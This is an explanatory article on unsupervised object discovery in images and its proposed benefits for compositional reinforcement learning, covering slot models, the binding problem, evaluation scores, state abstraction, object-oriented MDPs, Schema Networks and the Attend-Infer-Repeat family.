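# Unsupervised object discovery from pixels and its role in compositional reinforcement learning

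## What does it mean to find objects in pixels without labels?

Unsupervised object discovery means training a neural network to split images or video into separate objects without labels for what or where those objects are. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. In ordinary supervised vision, people first outline objects such as cars and cats in thousands of pictures, and the network learns to reproduce the outlines. Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of object discovery and use the term for sorting images by what they show, drawing boxes around objects, drawing pixel-exact masks, and decomposing a scene into parts that each get their own description. Decomposition matters most for agents that learn by reward,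 because they act on the descriptions.

### One screen, three descriptions

In a frame of Pong, the early video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a person sees the paddles, the ball and perhaps a score, but a program receives only a grid of numbers. One of the models in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) takes frames of 128 by 128 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each frame is therefore 49,152 numbers, none of which marks where the ball ends and the background begins.

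A network called an encoder turns this grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent code. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared three forms that the code can take:

- **One vector for the whole screen.** A vector is just an ordered list of numbers. Here the height of the ball may affect every number in the list a little, and so may the height of each paddle. This is an unstructured state.
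- **A grid of vectors, one per region.** The designer fixes the regions in advance, so a paddle can fill several of them, and a moving ball passes from one vector to the next.
- **A set of vectors, one per object.** This is an object-centric representation. Many methods produce it with slots, interchangeable vectors that each have room for one object. The order of the set carries no meaning, and a screen with more objects simply takes more vectors.

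An encoder still needs something to learn from, and without labels the usual choice is copying. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original pixel values $x_i$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

This squared error is the reconstruction loss. The code is far smaller than the image, so the copy can be good only if the code keeps most of what varies from frame to frame. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), which introduced the most widely used slot method, uses this loss as its only training signal.

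The formula has no term for objects, so the architecture has to steer the model towards them. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common arrangement. The decoder turns each slot separately into a small picture and a mask, which is a weight at every pixel for how much of that slot's picture shows there. The weighted pictures add up to the final copy. After training, researchers read the masks as the objects the model has found.

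The loss also gives small objects little weight, which is a problem in games. It averages over pixels, and a ball of a dozen pixels occupies less than a thousandth of a 128-by-128 frame, so a model can leave the ball out and still copy the screen almost perfectly.

### The agent that uses the description

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. In one of the tasks that Yoon and colleagues built, the agent is a red circle, the target is a blue square, and there are other shapes around them. The state is the situation at a given moment, which the agent receives only as pixels. Its actions are steps in the four compass directions. It gets a positive reward when it reaches the blue square, but if it touches another shape, the round ends with no reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from a description of the state, and learning shifts the policy towards actions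 that bring more reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and use it for planning or for training on the outcomes it predicts.

A researcher can train the encoder on the reward together with the policy, or train it beforehand on reconstruction and keep it fixed while the agent learns (a frozen encoder). The policy cannot recover information that a frozen encoder discards.

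### The binding problem

Suppose an encoder describes a scene by listing its features. A picture of a red square and a blue circle gives the list "red, blue, square, circle", and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. An agent told to reach the blue square could not tell from this list whether there is one. Keeping together the features that belong to the same object is called binding, and the difficulty of doing this in a neural network is called the binding problem.

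Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put this in terms of two codes. The feature code $F$ has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is somewhere in the scene and 0 if not. The object code $O$ has one entry per possible object. With the entries of $O$ in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the two pictures come out as follows:

| Scene | Feature code $F$ | Object code $O$ |
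|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Binding information is then the mutual information $I(O;Z)$ between the object code and the network's representation $Z$, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. If these two scenes are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the feature code is missing exactly one bit.

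A separate detector for each combination, such as "red square" or "red circle", could fix this but would require many more detectors. Ten colours and ten shapes would take a hundred detectors instead of twenty, and adding ten textures would raise the number to a thousand. A worse problem, which Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, is that features specific to each object have no common format, so the objects are hard to compare. A network that learns something about red squares therefore has no obvious way to apply it to red circles.

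Huang and colleagues measured this problem in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. They trained small networks, called probes, to read the object code off these vectors. In a scene with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. A grid of vectors can therefore preserve the pairings without slots. But a successful probe shows only that the information is recoverable, and a system built on such vectors may still fail to use it. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, note that models combining vision with language still fail persistently on scenes with several objects. When they fine-tuned such models to point at objects one at a time, by writing out coordinates,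 the binding errors disappeared.

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts, and much of the later literature uses their division.

*Segregation* is forming entities out of raw input. Predictability is a guide to where an object ends. In an image of three balloons in front of a forest, you can guess the hidden half of a balloon from the visible half, but you can't infer a completely hidden balloon from the trees around it. On this view, an object is a region whose parts predict one another well and predict their surroundings poorly.

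*Representation* means keeping the entities separate once they are formed, while describing them all in the same format. The separation must not depend on appearance, or two identical balls would become a single entity.

*Composition* means relating entities to reach new conclusions. For example, if a circle outweighs a square on a pair of scales, and a star outweighs the circle, anyone who has seen both weighings can predict that the star will outweigh the square, even though those two were never weighed against each other.

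They go further and claim that failure to bind is the underlying cause of neural networks' poor generalisation. They base this on a survey of neuroscience, psychology and machine learning rather than an experiment that isolates binding as the cause, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis about why an agent might need objects.

### Separating objects is not separating properties

Separating objects from one another is different from separating the properties of each object. A model may give a red square one vector and a blue circle another, but still mix colour, shape and position within each vector, so that sliding the square to the left changes every number in its vector. A disentangled representation gives each independent factor its own part of the vector. Majellaro and colleagues built a model that divides every object's vector into four blocks, for shape, texture, position and scale,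 and fixes the place of each block before training. This let them move a texture from one object to another of a different shape. Plain Slot Attention separates objects but does not divide each object's vector this clearly.

A representation can also separate factors without separating objects. A single vector for the whole screen might have one entry for the left paddle's height and another for the right paddle's. Majellaro and colleagues observe that objects in such a vector cannot share features for the properties they have in common. A rule about height learned for one paddle would have to be learned again for the other. Whether a method can recover objects or factors from unlabelled data, even in principle, is a separate mathematical question.

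### How researchers score the result

Training uses no labels, but testing does. Researchers take scenes where they know the true objects and compare.

The usual score for models that output boxes is the detection F-score, $2PR/(P+R)$. This is the harmonic mean of precision $P$, the share of detected objects that are real, and recall $R$, the share of real objects that the model detected. Computing it requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as a hit. A common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Delfosse and colleagues found IoU misleading for Atari games, because a box centred on the object but three times as wide and three times as tall as the true box scores only 1/9. They instead counted a hit when the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes was less than half the true box's diagonal.

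For models that output masks, the standard score is FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index. It runs over pairs of foreground pixels. Let $a$ be the number of pairs that lie together both in a true object and in a predicted group, $t$ the number together in the truth, $p$ the number together in the prediction, and $n$ the number of all pairs. Chance alone would give $E = tp/n$ agreements, and

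$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(t+p)-E}$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Mean best overlap (mBO) is simpler. It finds the predicted mask with the highest IoU for each true object, then averages those IoUs.

In a small example, an image contains two objects, A and B, each a block of two by two pixels. The model gives B one code but splits A across two, one for its left column and one for its right. There are 8 foreground pixels, so there are $n = 28$ pairs. Each true object contains 6 pairs, so $t = 12$. The model keeps together 6 pairs in B and 1 in each half of A, so $p = 8$, and all of those are correct, so $a = 8$. Then $E = 12 \times 8 / 28 \approx 3.43$, and FG-ARI is $4.57/6.57 \approx 0.70$. The best mask for A has an IoU of 0.5 and the mask for B has an IoU of 1, so mBO is their average, 0.75. The model outputs three objects. B and one half of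 A count as hits and the other half of A counts as a duplicate, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F-score is 0.80.

Two other mistakes are worth putting next to it.

| Mistake | FG-ARI | mBO | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A split across two codes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The same split, and B's mask also covers four background pixels beside it | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A's two columns are really separate objects, and the model merges them | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

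FG-ARI cannot distinguish any of these. It ignores the background, so a mask that spills into it isn't penalized. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) therefore prefers an IoU score that includes the background. FG-ARI also doesn't distinguish splitting from merging. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate precision and recall versions to tell them apart. In the table's first row, precision is 1 and recall is 0.53, and in the last row the values are swapped.

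Scores with the same name are not always comparable either. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) define mBO as above, with one value per true object. The written definition in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) averages over predicted masks instead, which would change the 0.75 in the first row to 0.67.

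A model can also produce good masks but encode the objects poorly. Delfosse and colleagues distinguish failing to detect an object from detecting it but describing it poorly. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) argue in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* that mask scores are a poor proxy for usefulness, and describe cases where information about one object is spread over several slots.

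### Wheel or car?

All of these scores depend on someone knowing the right objects, but Greff and colleagues note that no field has settled on a general definition of "object". *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chair, which is equally one object or a back, a seat and legs. The reconstruction loss used in training does not favour either description.

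The number of slots largely determines what a model treats as an object. Slot Attention reached an FG-ARI of 98.5% on greyscale pictures of a few plain synthetic shapes. On everyday photographs, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that DINOSAUR, a slot model designed for such images, scored 39.9% with seven slots but only 20.3% with 35. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a model trained with far too many slots cuts objects into pieces, and that changing the number after training does not fix this. Representing wholes and parts at separate levels has not yet solved the problem. The two-level models that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built located only about 2% of the parts marked by human annotators.

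Greff and colleagues think the task should determine how finely a scene is divided into objects. Someone moving a stack of chairs can best treat the stack as one object, someone counting the chairs needs to pick out each one, and someone repairing a chair needs to pick out its parts. In games, too, the objects that matter depend on the task. Delfosse and colleagues tested one detector, SPACE, on the Atari game Boxing, and its F-score was 58.8% when they counted only the objects that matter for play, but 24.5% when they also counted displays such as the score.

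## Why is an unstructured state thought to hold agents back?

A description of the screen that is good enough for one goal may lack what the next goal needs. Many researchers argue that a single vector for the whole scene makes this problem worse than it has to be. Their argument has three premises, which experiments can test separately:

- **Counting.** Several objects can be arranged in far too many ways to learn one by one, but rules about single objects and pairs have few cases.
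- **Reuse.** What an agent learns about one object should carry over to others like it.
- **Addressability.** A goal such as "move the blue block" needs something in the state for "the blue block" to refer to.

### When two states can share a description

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a factor that discounts later rewards. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman define a state abstraction as a function $\phi: S \to \bar{S}$ from the original states to abstract ones. The agent sees only $\phi(s)$, so it must treat states with the same $\phi(s)$ alike.

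The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives a strict condition for safe merging, known as model-irrelevance. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a description only if, for every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar{s}'$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=\bar{s}'} T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s':\,\phi(s')=\bar{s}'} T(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

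In words, merged states must give the same rewards and lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities.

Suppose a red block and a blue block slide on separate tracks with ten positions each, which gives 100 states. At each step, the agent can push either block one position left or right, or wait. It earns a reward for each step the red block spends at position 5. An abstraction that keeps only the red block's position meets the condition and reduces the 100 states to ten, so it suits this task very well.

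Suppose the reward now depends on the blue block instead. The agent should push the block right when it is at position 2 and left when it is at position 8. The abstraction merges these two states, so a policy that uses it must act the same way in both. The blocks still move as before, but the condition fails because it includes the reward, which has changed.

Walsh and colleagues show that an abstraction can lose useful information by fitting one task too closely. In their small grid world, a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the best action and its value requires both positions. Preserving only the best action requires just the horizontal position, but an agent that plans with that alone can end up with a worse policy. For transfer, they propose keeping every feature that mattered in at least one earlier task, though they note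 that this may not be enough if the earlier tasks were few or the new one is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* offers abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks, but the guarantees do not cover goals outside that distribution.

None of this involves objects. The condition restricts which states an encoder may merge, but not how the code is arranged. An encoder that gives every state its own vector merges nothing, so it meets the condition however thoroughly it mixes the blocks together. Recent formal work doesn't involve objects either. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) express the condition as an equation: encoding a state and then taking a step in the abstract system must give the same result as taking the step first and then encoding. They prove that value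 functions, safety properties and measures of similarity between states can then transfer between the original system and the abstract one. "Compositional" in their title means that they build these properties up from one-step descriptions, not that scenes are made of parts. Since an unstructured vector may contain all the same information as a description in terms of objects, the case for objects has to rest on what an agent can *learn* from each.

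### Counting scenes and counting rules

Five objects that can each be in one of ten positions can form $10^5 = 100{,}000$ scenes, and a sixth object raises this to a million. A rule for how one object moves has to cover only 10 cases, and a rule for how two objects affect each other has to cover $10 \times 10 = 100$. If every pair obeys the same rule, those 100 cases cover all ten pairs among the five objects, and a sixth object adds no new cases.

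The saving depends on the world as well as on the description. If an object's next position depended on all five positions at once, the rule would again have 100,000 cases, and separate codes would not reduce them. The count also assumes a learner that treats every scene as unrelated to the others, like a table with one row per scene. Neural networks interpolate between examples, so they may need far fewer than 100,000. There are regularities an agent could exploit, but we can't conclude from the count alone that a network with an unstructured state will miss them.

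### Reusing what one object taught

*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) turned this idea into a formal model, the object-oriented MDP. Every object belongs to a class, such as Taxi or Wall, and has attributes, such as its coordinates. The state is the list of all the objects' attributes. The chosen action and the relations between objects, such as "touching to the north", determine which attributes change. These rules apply to classes, so if a taxi cannot drive north through one wall, it cannot drive north through any wall. An ordinary MDP instead treats each blocked square as a separate fact.

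Their learning algorithm, DOORMAX, describes each situation in their Taxi game by seven yes-or-no conditions, the fourth of which records whether there is a wall to the west. If the taxi moves east successfully in situations 1001001 and 1000001, the algorithm combines the two into 100\*001, meaning that a wall to the west makes no difference to moving east. Diuk and colleagues prove that, for one action, one attribute and one type of effect, the algorithm needs at most $nk+k+1$ such corrections, where $n$ is the number of conditions and $k$ the largest number of different effects. The number of states does not appear in this bound. However, the bound covers only deterministic worlds and leaves out attempts in which nothing happened, of which there can be very many in the worst case.

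They then compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, an algorithm that explores in a similar way but stores the state as separate variables, such as the taxi's horizontal and vertical position. Both had to learn to pick up and deliver a passenger, first on a small grid and then on a larger one.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps to learn, Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |
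| Steps to learn, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |

The losing algorithm's state was already structured as separate variables, but it had to relearn the effect of a move for each position. Most of DOORMAX's gain therefore came from sharing rules across positions and walls, which separate variables alone do not provide. DOORMAX needed less experience but did not save computing time, since its time per step grew 21-fold, to nearly the same as its rival's.

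Diuk and colleagues wrote the classes and relations by hand, and left learning the object definitions and classes automatically to future work. In a second test, on the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall, a simple routine identified objects by colour clusters, and DOORMAX learned an optimal route after 494 actions. The choice of relations also limits what such a system can learn. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original framework learns only some classes of task efficiently. They propose a framework that covers more, and show that it can carry learned rules of movement to new tasks without further training.

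Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, found objects without labels. They wanted a description whose elements an agent can combine without limit, as sentences combine words, and they thought a fixed-size vector was inadequate for this. In their test game, the agent moves a plus sign, crosses give a point and circles take one away. They trained a small network to reproduce 5,000 random screens. The system then picked out the places where the network responded most strongly, sorted them into types by the pattern of the response, and tracked them from frame to frame.

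For each pair of types $i$ and $j$, the agent learned a separate table $Q^{ij}(s^{ij},a)$, which estimates the future reward for action $a$ when two such objects stand in relative position $s^{ij}$. To choose an action, it added up the tables that applied to nearby objects:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i,j} Q^{ij}(s^{ij},a)$$

This is the pair rule from the counting argument, with one table serving every plus sign and cross wherever they are on the screen.

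Garnelo and colleagues compared their symbolic agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that estimates the value of each action directly from pixels. They measured the share of collected objects that were crosses, which would be about 50% by chance. When the objects always stood in the same grid, DQN reached 100% and the symbolic agent only about 70%. When the objects moved to random places in every game, DQN stayed around 50% and the symbolic agent again reached about 70%. The results were similar when both agents trained on the grid and then faced random layouts.

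DQN got a perfect score on the grid by learning to move down the diagonal, where it met only crosses. This supports the reuse premise, but the two agents differed in more than their use of objects. The symbolic agent also used relative positions and ignored anything far away, and both choices suit this game. DQN had only 1,000 rounds of 100 steps to learn, and Garnelo and colleagues allow that it might eventually master the random game if it trained on it. The objects were also very easy to find because they were three plain shapes on an even background.

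### Goals that name an object

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues shifted attention from new layouts to new goals. Their example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN reached less than 10% of a professional player's score after about 924 hours of play, though improved versions reached 96%. Lake and colleagues were more interested in eleven other goals that a person who knows the game could take up immediately, such as catching as many fish as possible, finishing as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or touching every ice floe exactly once.

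These goals require an agent to track different things. To stop near 300 points, it has to track and control its score, but it does not need to pick out any particular object. To catch fish, it must know which things on the screen are fish. Touching each floe once is harder still, because the floes look alike and the agent has to remember which ones it has already visited. It cannot do this from a description that records only that floes are present, and this limitation is a form of the binding problem.

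Lake and colleagues expected a trained DQN to fail badly if someone changed its goal or the colours of the objects without retraining it. They inferred this from how such networks learn, and did not test the eleven goals. They also proposed that a compositional description would help with later levels of Frostbite, which have new numbers and combinations of objects. In their view, the agent should store each floe as an instance of the same kind of object, so that what it knows about one applies to all.

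### Breakout with the objects supplied

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early test of these ideas on transfer. It used Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A schema is a small cause-and-effect rule. If all its preconditions hold, such as a ball being next to a brick, it predicts an attribute at the next moment or a reward. Several schemas can predict the same event, and any one of them is enough. The model learns schemas as templates that apply to any matching entities. To act, the model picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it.

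Kansky and colleagues assumed that a vision system had already found and tracked the objects, so Schema Networks did not have to discover them. They gave the model each pixel of each object as a separate entity, labelled with the part it belonged to. They compared the model with A3C, a neural agent that learns a policy directly from reward. One version of A3C received only the image, and the other also received 34 image layers marking shapes and the parts of the paddle. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a miniature version. Neither trained on the variations below.

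| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target reappears at random | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The scores are averages per game, and A3C's are averages of its best two training runs out of five. Schema Networks outscored A3C by a wide margin in every comparison. In a further test, each brick added or subtracted a point depending on its colour. The agents trained with the colours scattered, then played with all the bricks that added points on one side. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 and tended to aim for that side, while A3C averaged 1.55 with the entity information and −3.80 without it.

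The middle column of the table shows that extra information about objects improved A3C's average on two variations and made almost no difference on the other two, and that its scores varied widely from game to game. An agent can evidently have information about objects and still fail to transfer what it has learned. Schema Networks also had a planner and rules that it could apply to any matching entity, so its success cannot be credited to object information alone. A3C's failure is not a fair test of object-centric codes either, because it received the information as extra image layers rather than as a separate vector for each object. The games also had no randomness, and their entity labels were always correct, which an agent cannot expect from a system that has to discover objects itself.

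### Helpful, the main bottleneck, or required

Writers on this subject often move between three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that, other things being equal, an agent with object-centric codes learns faster or transfers better. A controlled comparison can test this, and the answer may differ from task to task. Yoon and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that earlier work had largely assumed these benefits without testing them systematically. In their tests, pre-trained object codes gave a clear advantage when the agent had to compare objects, but not in every task that involved objects.

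A stronger claim is that the lack of objects is the *main* bottleneck. This is close to the view of Greff and colleagues, who trace poor generalisation to a failure of binding. If they are right, giving an ordinary agent a correct set of objects, in a form it can use, should close most of the generalisation gap. A3C's results with entity information are a reason for caution, but they don't refute the claim, because the information may not have been in a form the agent could use.

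The strongest claim is that no agent can recombine what it knows without representing objects. Lake and colleagues come close to this when they write that a model "must include explicit representations of objects, identity, and relations". But they mean a model that captures the full compositional ability of the human mind, and they take no position on whether its ingredients are built in or learned. Greff and colleagues emphasize binding but reject the need for explicit symbols, citing the brain as evidence that a system only has to behave as if it manipulated symbols.

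### The structure may already be there

That concession leads to the main objection, which is that an unstructured state may contain objects implicitly. Return to the two blocks, with the red one at position $r = 3$ and the blue one at $b = 7$. Let the code be the pair

$$z = (r+b,\; r-b) = (10,\,-4).$$

Moving either block changes both numbers, so neither number describes just one block. The blue block's position can still be recovered, since $b = (z_1 - z_2)/2 = 7$. A policy network whose first layer learned this subtraction could carry out "move the blue block" without a separate slot for that block.

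The same reply applies to the other two premises. A network might learn one rule for how objects move and apply it to each position it recovers, which would give it both reuse and the savings from counting. Lake and colleagues describe a long tradition in psychology whose researchers expect this. These researchers trained fairly generic networks that behaved as if they had learned explicit rules, such as how to form the past tense of English verbs. They regarded objects and rules as useful but potentially misleading descriptions of what such networks do.

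The objection also has to assume that training will teach the network to treat a new block like the old ones. The decoding formula in the two-block example works for exactly two blocks. A third needs another number in the code and a new formula, and nothing in the vector makes the network treat that block like the others. Whether training does so is a question for experiments. Lake and colleagues suggested testing a network that has learned to predict balls bouncing in a box by changing the number of balls, their shapes, or the shape and tilt of the box. If an ordinary network still predicted well, that would count against the claim that an agent needs explicit objects, but explicit objects might still let it learn from less experience.

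## How do attend-and-infer models find objects one at a time?

*Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) introduced AIR, a neural network that learns to pick objects out of unlabelled images one at a time and to stop when none are left. Researchers extended it until about 2020, with models such as SQAIR, SPAIR, SPACE and SCALOR. Other methods have since replaced this family, but it is still a good introduction to the subject because its codes are easy to read. Each object gets a yes-or-no value for whether it is there, a few numbers for where it is, and a vector for what it looks like.

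### A recipe for drawing a scene

AIR starts from a generative model, which is a recipe for producing images at random. For pictures of scattered handwritten digits, the recipe is:

1. Draw the number of objects $n$ from a geometric distribution, in which each further object is less likely by the same factor.
2. For each object $i$, draw an appearance code $z^i_{\text{what}}$ of 50 numbers from a normal distribution.
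3. Draw a pose $z^i_{\text{where}}$ of three numbers, which set the object's size and its horizontal and vertical position.
4. Let a decoder network turn the appearance code into a small picture, then scale and shift that picture into place on an empty canvas.
5. Add up the pictures, then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

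The designers fix every part of this procedure except the decoder's weights, which are learned in training. The only assumption built in beforehand is that a scene consists of a few things, each in one place, that a single decoder can draw. The decoder has to learn from the images what those things look like.

Finding objects means running the recipe backwards, from an image $x$ to the count and codes $z$ that probably produced it. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but it requires the total probability of the image,

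$$p(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(n)\int p(z\mid n)\,p(x\mid z)\,dz,$$

which covers every possible count, appearance and pose. (An empty scene adds a term for $n=0$.) This is intractable when $p(x\mid z)$ contains a neural network, so AIR trains a second network to estimate the answer directly from the image.

### Attend, infer, repeat

The second network, called the inference network, is recurrent. It runs several times on the same image and carries a memory from each step to the next. Step $i$ goes as follows:

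- The network outputs a probability that there is another object to describe, and the model draws $z^i_{\text{pres}}$, which is 1 or 0, with that probability. A 0 ends the process.
- After a 1, the model draws a pose $z^i_{\text{where}}$ from a distribution that the network also outputs. It uses the pose to cut a rectangular window out of the image and rescale it to a standard size. This is the attention window.
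- An encoder receives only the contents of the window and outputs a distribution for $z^i_{\text{what}}$.
- The decoder redraws the object from $z^i_{\text{what}}$, and the same pose puts the drawing back where the window came from.

An image with two digits should therefore produce the presence values 1, 1, 0. There is no separate output for the count, which is just the number of ones before the first zero. Written as one distribution, the network's estimate is

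$$q(z,z_{\text{pres}}\mid x)=q(z^{n+1}_{\text{pres}}=0\mid z^{1:n},x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q(z^i,z^i_{\text{pres}}=1\mid x,z^{1:i-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the objects already described, $z^{1:i-1}$, because the network needs this information to avoid describing the same digit twice.

Training adjusts both networks to raise a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability of the image, the variational lower bound:

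$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z,n)}{q(z,n\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,n\mid x)\,\|\,p(z,n)\big).$$

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. If the noise has a fixed size, this term is the reconstruction loss with the sign reversed and a different scale. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes inferred objects, poses and appearances that are unlikely under the generative model. Both terms are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The gap between $\mathcal{L}$ and $\log p(x)$ equals the divergence between the network's estimate and the true posterior, so improving the inference network narrows it.

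### Why the count comes out right

AIR is trained without labels for the number of digits. It infers the count from the balance between the two terms of its objective. As an invented example, suppose that each object adds a penalty of 17 nats: 3 for the higher count, 4 for the pose and 10 for the appearance. An image contains two digits and a stray mark. Drawing a digit correctly raises the log-likelihood by 60 nats, and drawing the mark raises it by 10. The objective is therefore highest when AIR draws both digits and leaves out the mark.

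| Description of the image | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One digit | 60 | 17 | 43 |
| Both digits | 120 | 34 | 86 |
| Both digits and the mark | 130 | 51 | 79 |
| Both digits, with one split into two objects | 120 | 51 | 69 |

Two objects give the best total. The mark isn't worth its 17 nats, and splitting a digit adds a cost without improving the copy.

The threshold depends on how much noise the designers assumed. With a standard deviation of 0.3, predicting a white pixel as white instead of black gains $1/(2\times0.3^2)\approx5.6$ nats, so four such pixels are enough to justify adding an object. With a standard deviation of 1, the gain is half a nat per pixel, so it takes 35 pixels. Predicting a white ball of a dozen pixels, as in Pong, would gain 67 nats in the first case and only 6 in the second, so the model would treat the ball as an object only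 in the first case.

### Training a yes-or-no decision

To raise $\mathcal{L}$, training uses its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. For the pose and appearance, the gradient is straightforward to compute using reparameterisation. The model draws noise $\xi$ from a fixed distribution and computes $z=\mu+\sigma\xi$, rather than drawing $z$ directly from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A small change in $\mu$ then makes a small, known change in $z$, and so in the drawing and in $\mathcal{L}$.

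It fails for presence. A slightly higher probability of an object usually leaves the drawn value at 0 or 1 exactly as it was, and occasionally flips it, so there is no small change to follow. AIR uses the likelihood-ratio estimator instead. If $\omega$ is the network output that sets the probability, and $\ell$ is the quantity inside the expectation in $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\omega}\approx\frac{\partial\log q(z_{\text{pres}}\mid\omega)}{\partial\omega}\,(\ell-b).$$

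Choices that turned out well become more probable, much as in reinforcement learning. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of $\ell$ made before the choice. It can greatly reduce the estimator's noise without changing its average.

For example, let the presence probability be 0.5, and let $\ell$ be 600 with the object and 557 without it. The true gradient with respect to the probability is 43. Without a baseline, a single draw gives either $2\times600=1{,}200$ or $-2\times557=-1{,}114$. These average to 43, but either one alone is a poor estimate. With a baseline of $b=578.5$, both draws give exactly 43. AIR trains further networks to predict a suitable baseline from the image and the objects found so far, though their predictions are never this accurate.

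Kosiorek, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Attend, Infer, Repeat*, found AIR's estimator fragile and very sensitive to settings, so they used a different one. Wang, Jamnik and Lio (2018), in *Unsupervised and interpretable scene discovery with Discrete-Attend-Infer-Repeat*, replaced the yes-or-no value during training with a number between 0 and 1 that noise and a scaling factor push towards 0 or 1. Reparameterisation works on this number, and none of their training runs collapsed. SPAIR, SPACE and SCALOR all use this kind of relaxation.

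### Two digits, then three

Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels, each with zero, one or two non-overlapping handwritten digits, and allowed it up to three steps per image. AIR learned to put a window around each digit, to leave the second step unused when there was only one digit, and never to use the third. The order in which it visited the digits depended on their positions, not on which digits they were, and differed between training runs. Wang and colleagues later measured AIR's count accuracy on similar images at 98.5%.

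Eslami and colleagues also trained classifiers to add two digits or judge whether they were in ascending order. Classifiers that used AIR's codes reached high accuracy with a fraction of the labelled examples that others needed. The comparison included DRAW, a model that generates an image in 40 steps that don't correspond to objects, and a network trained on raw pixels.

The objects AIR finds depend on what its decoder can draw easily. When Eslami and colleagues trained it on single handwritten characters from many alphabets, allowing up to four steps, it divided the characters into pieces resembling pen strokes.

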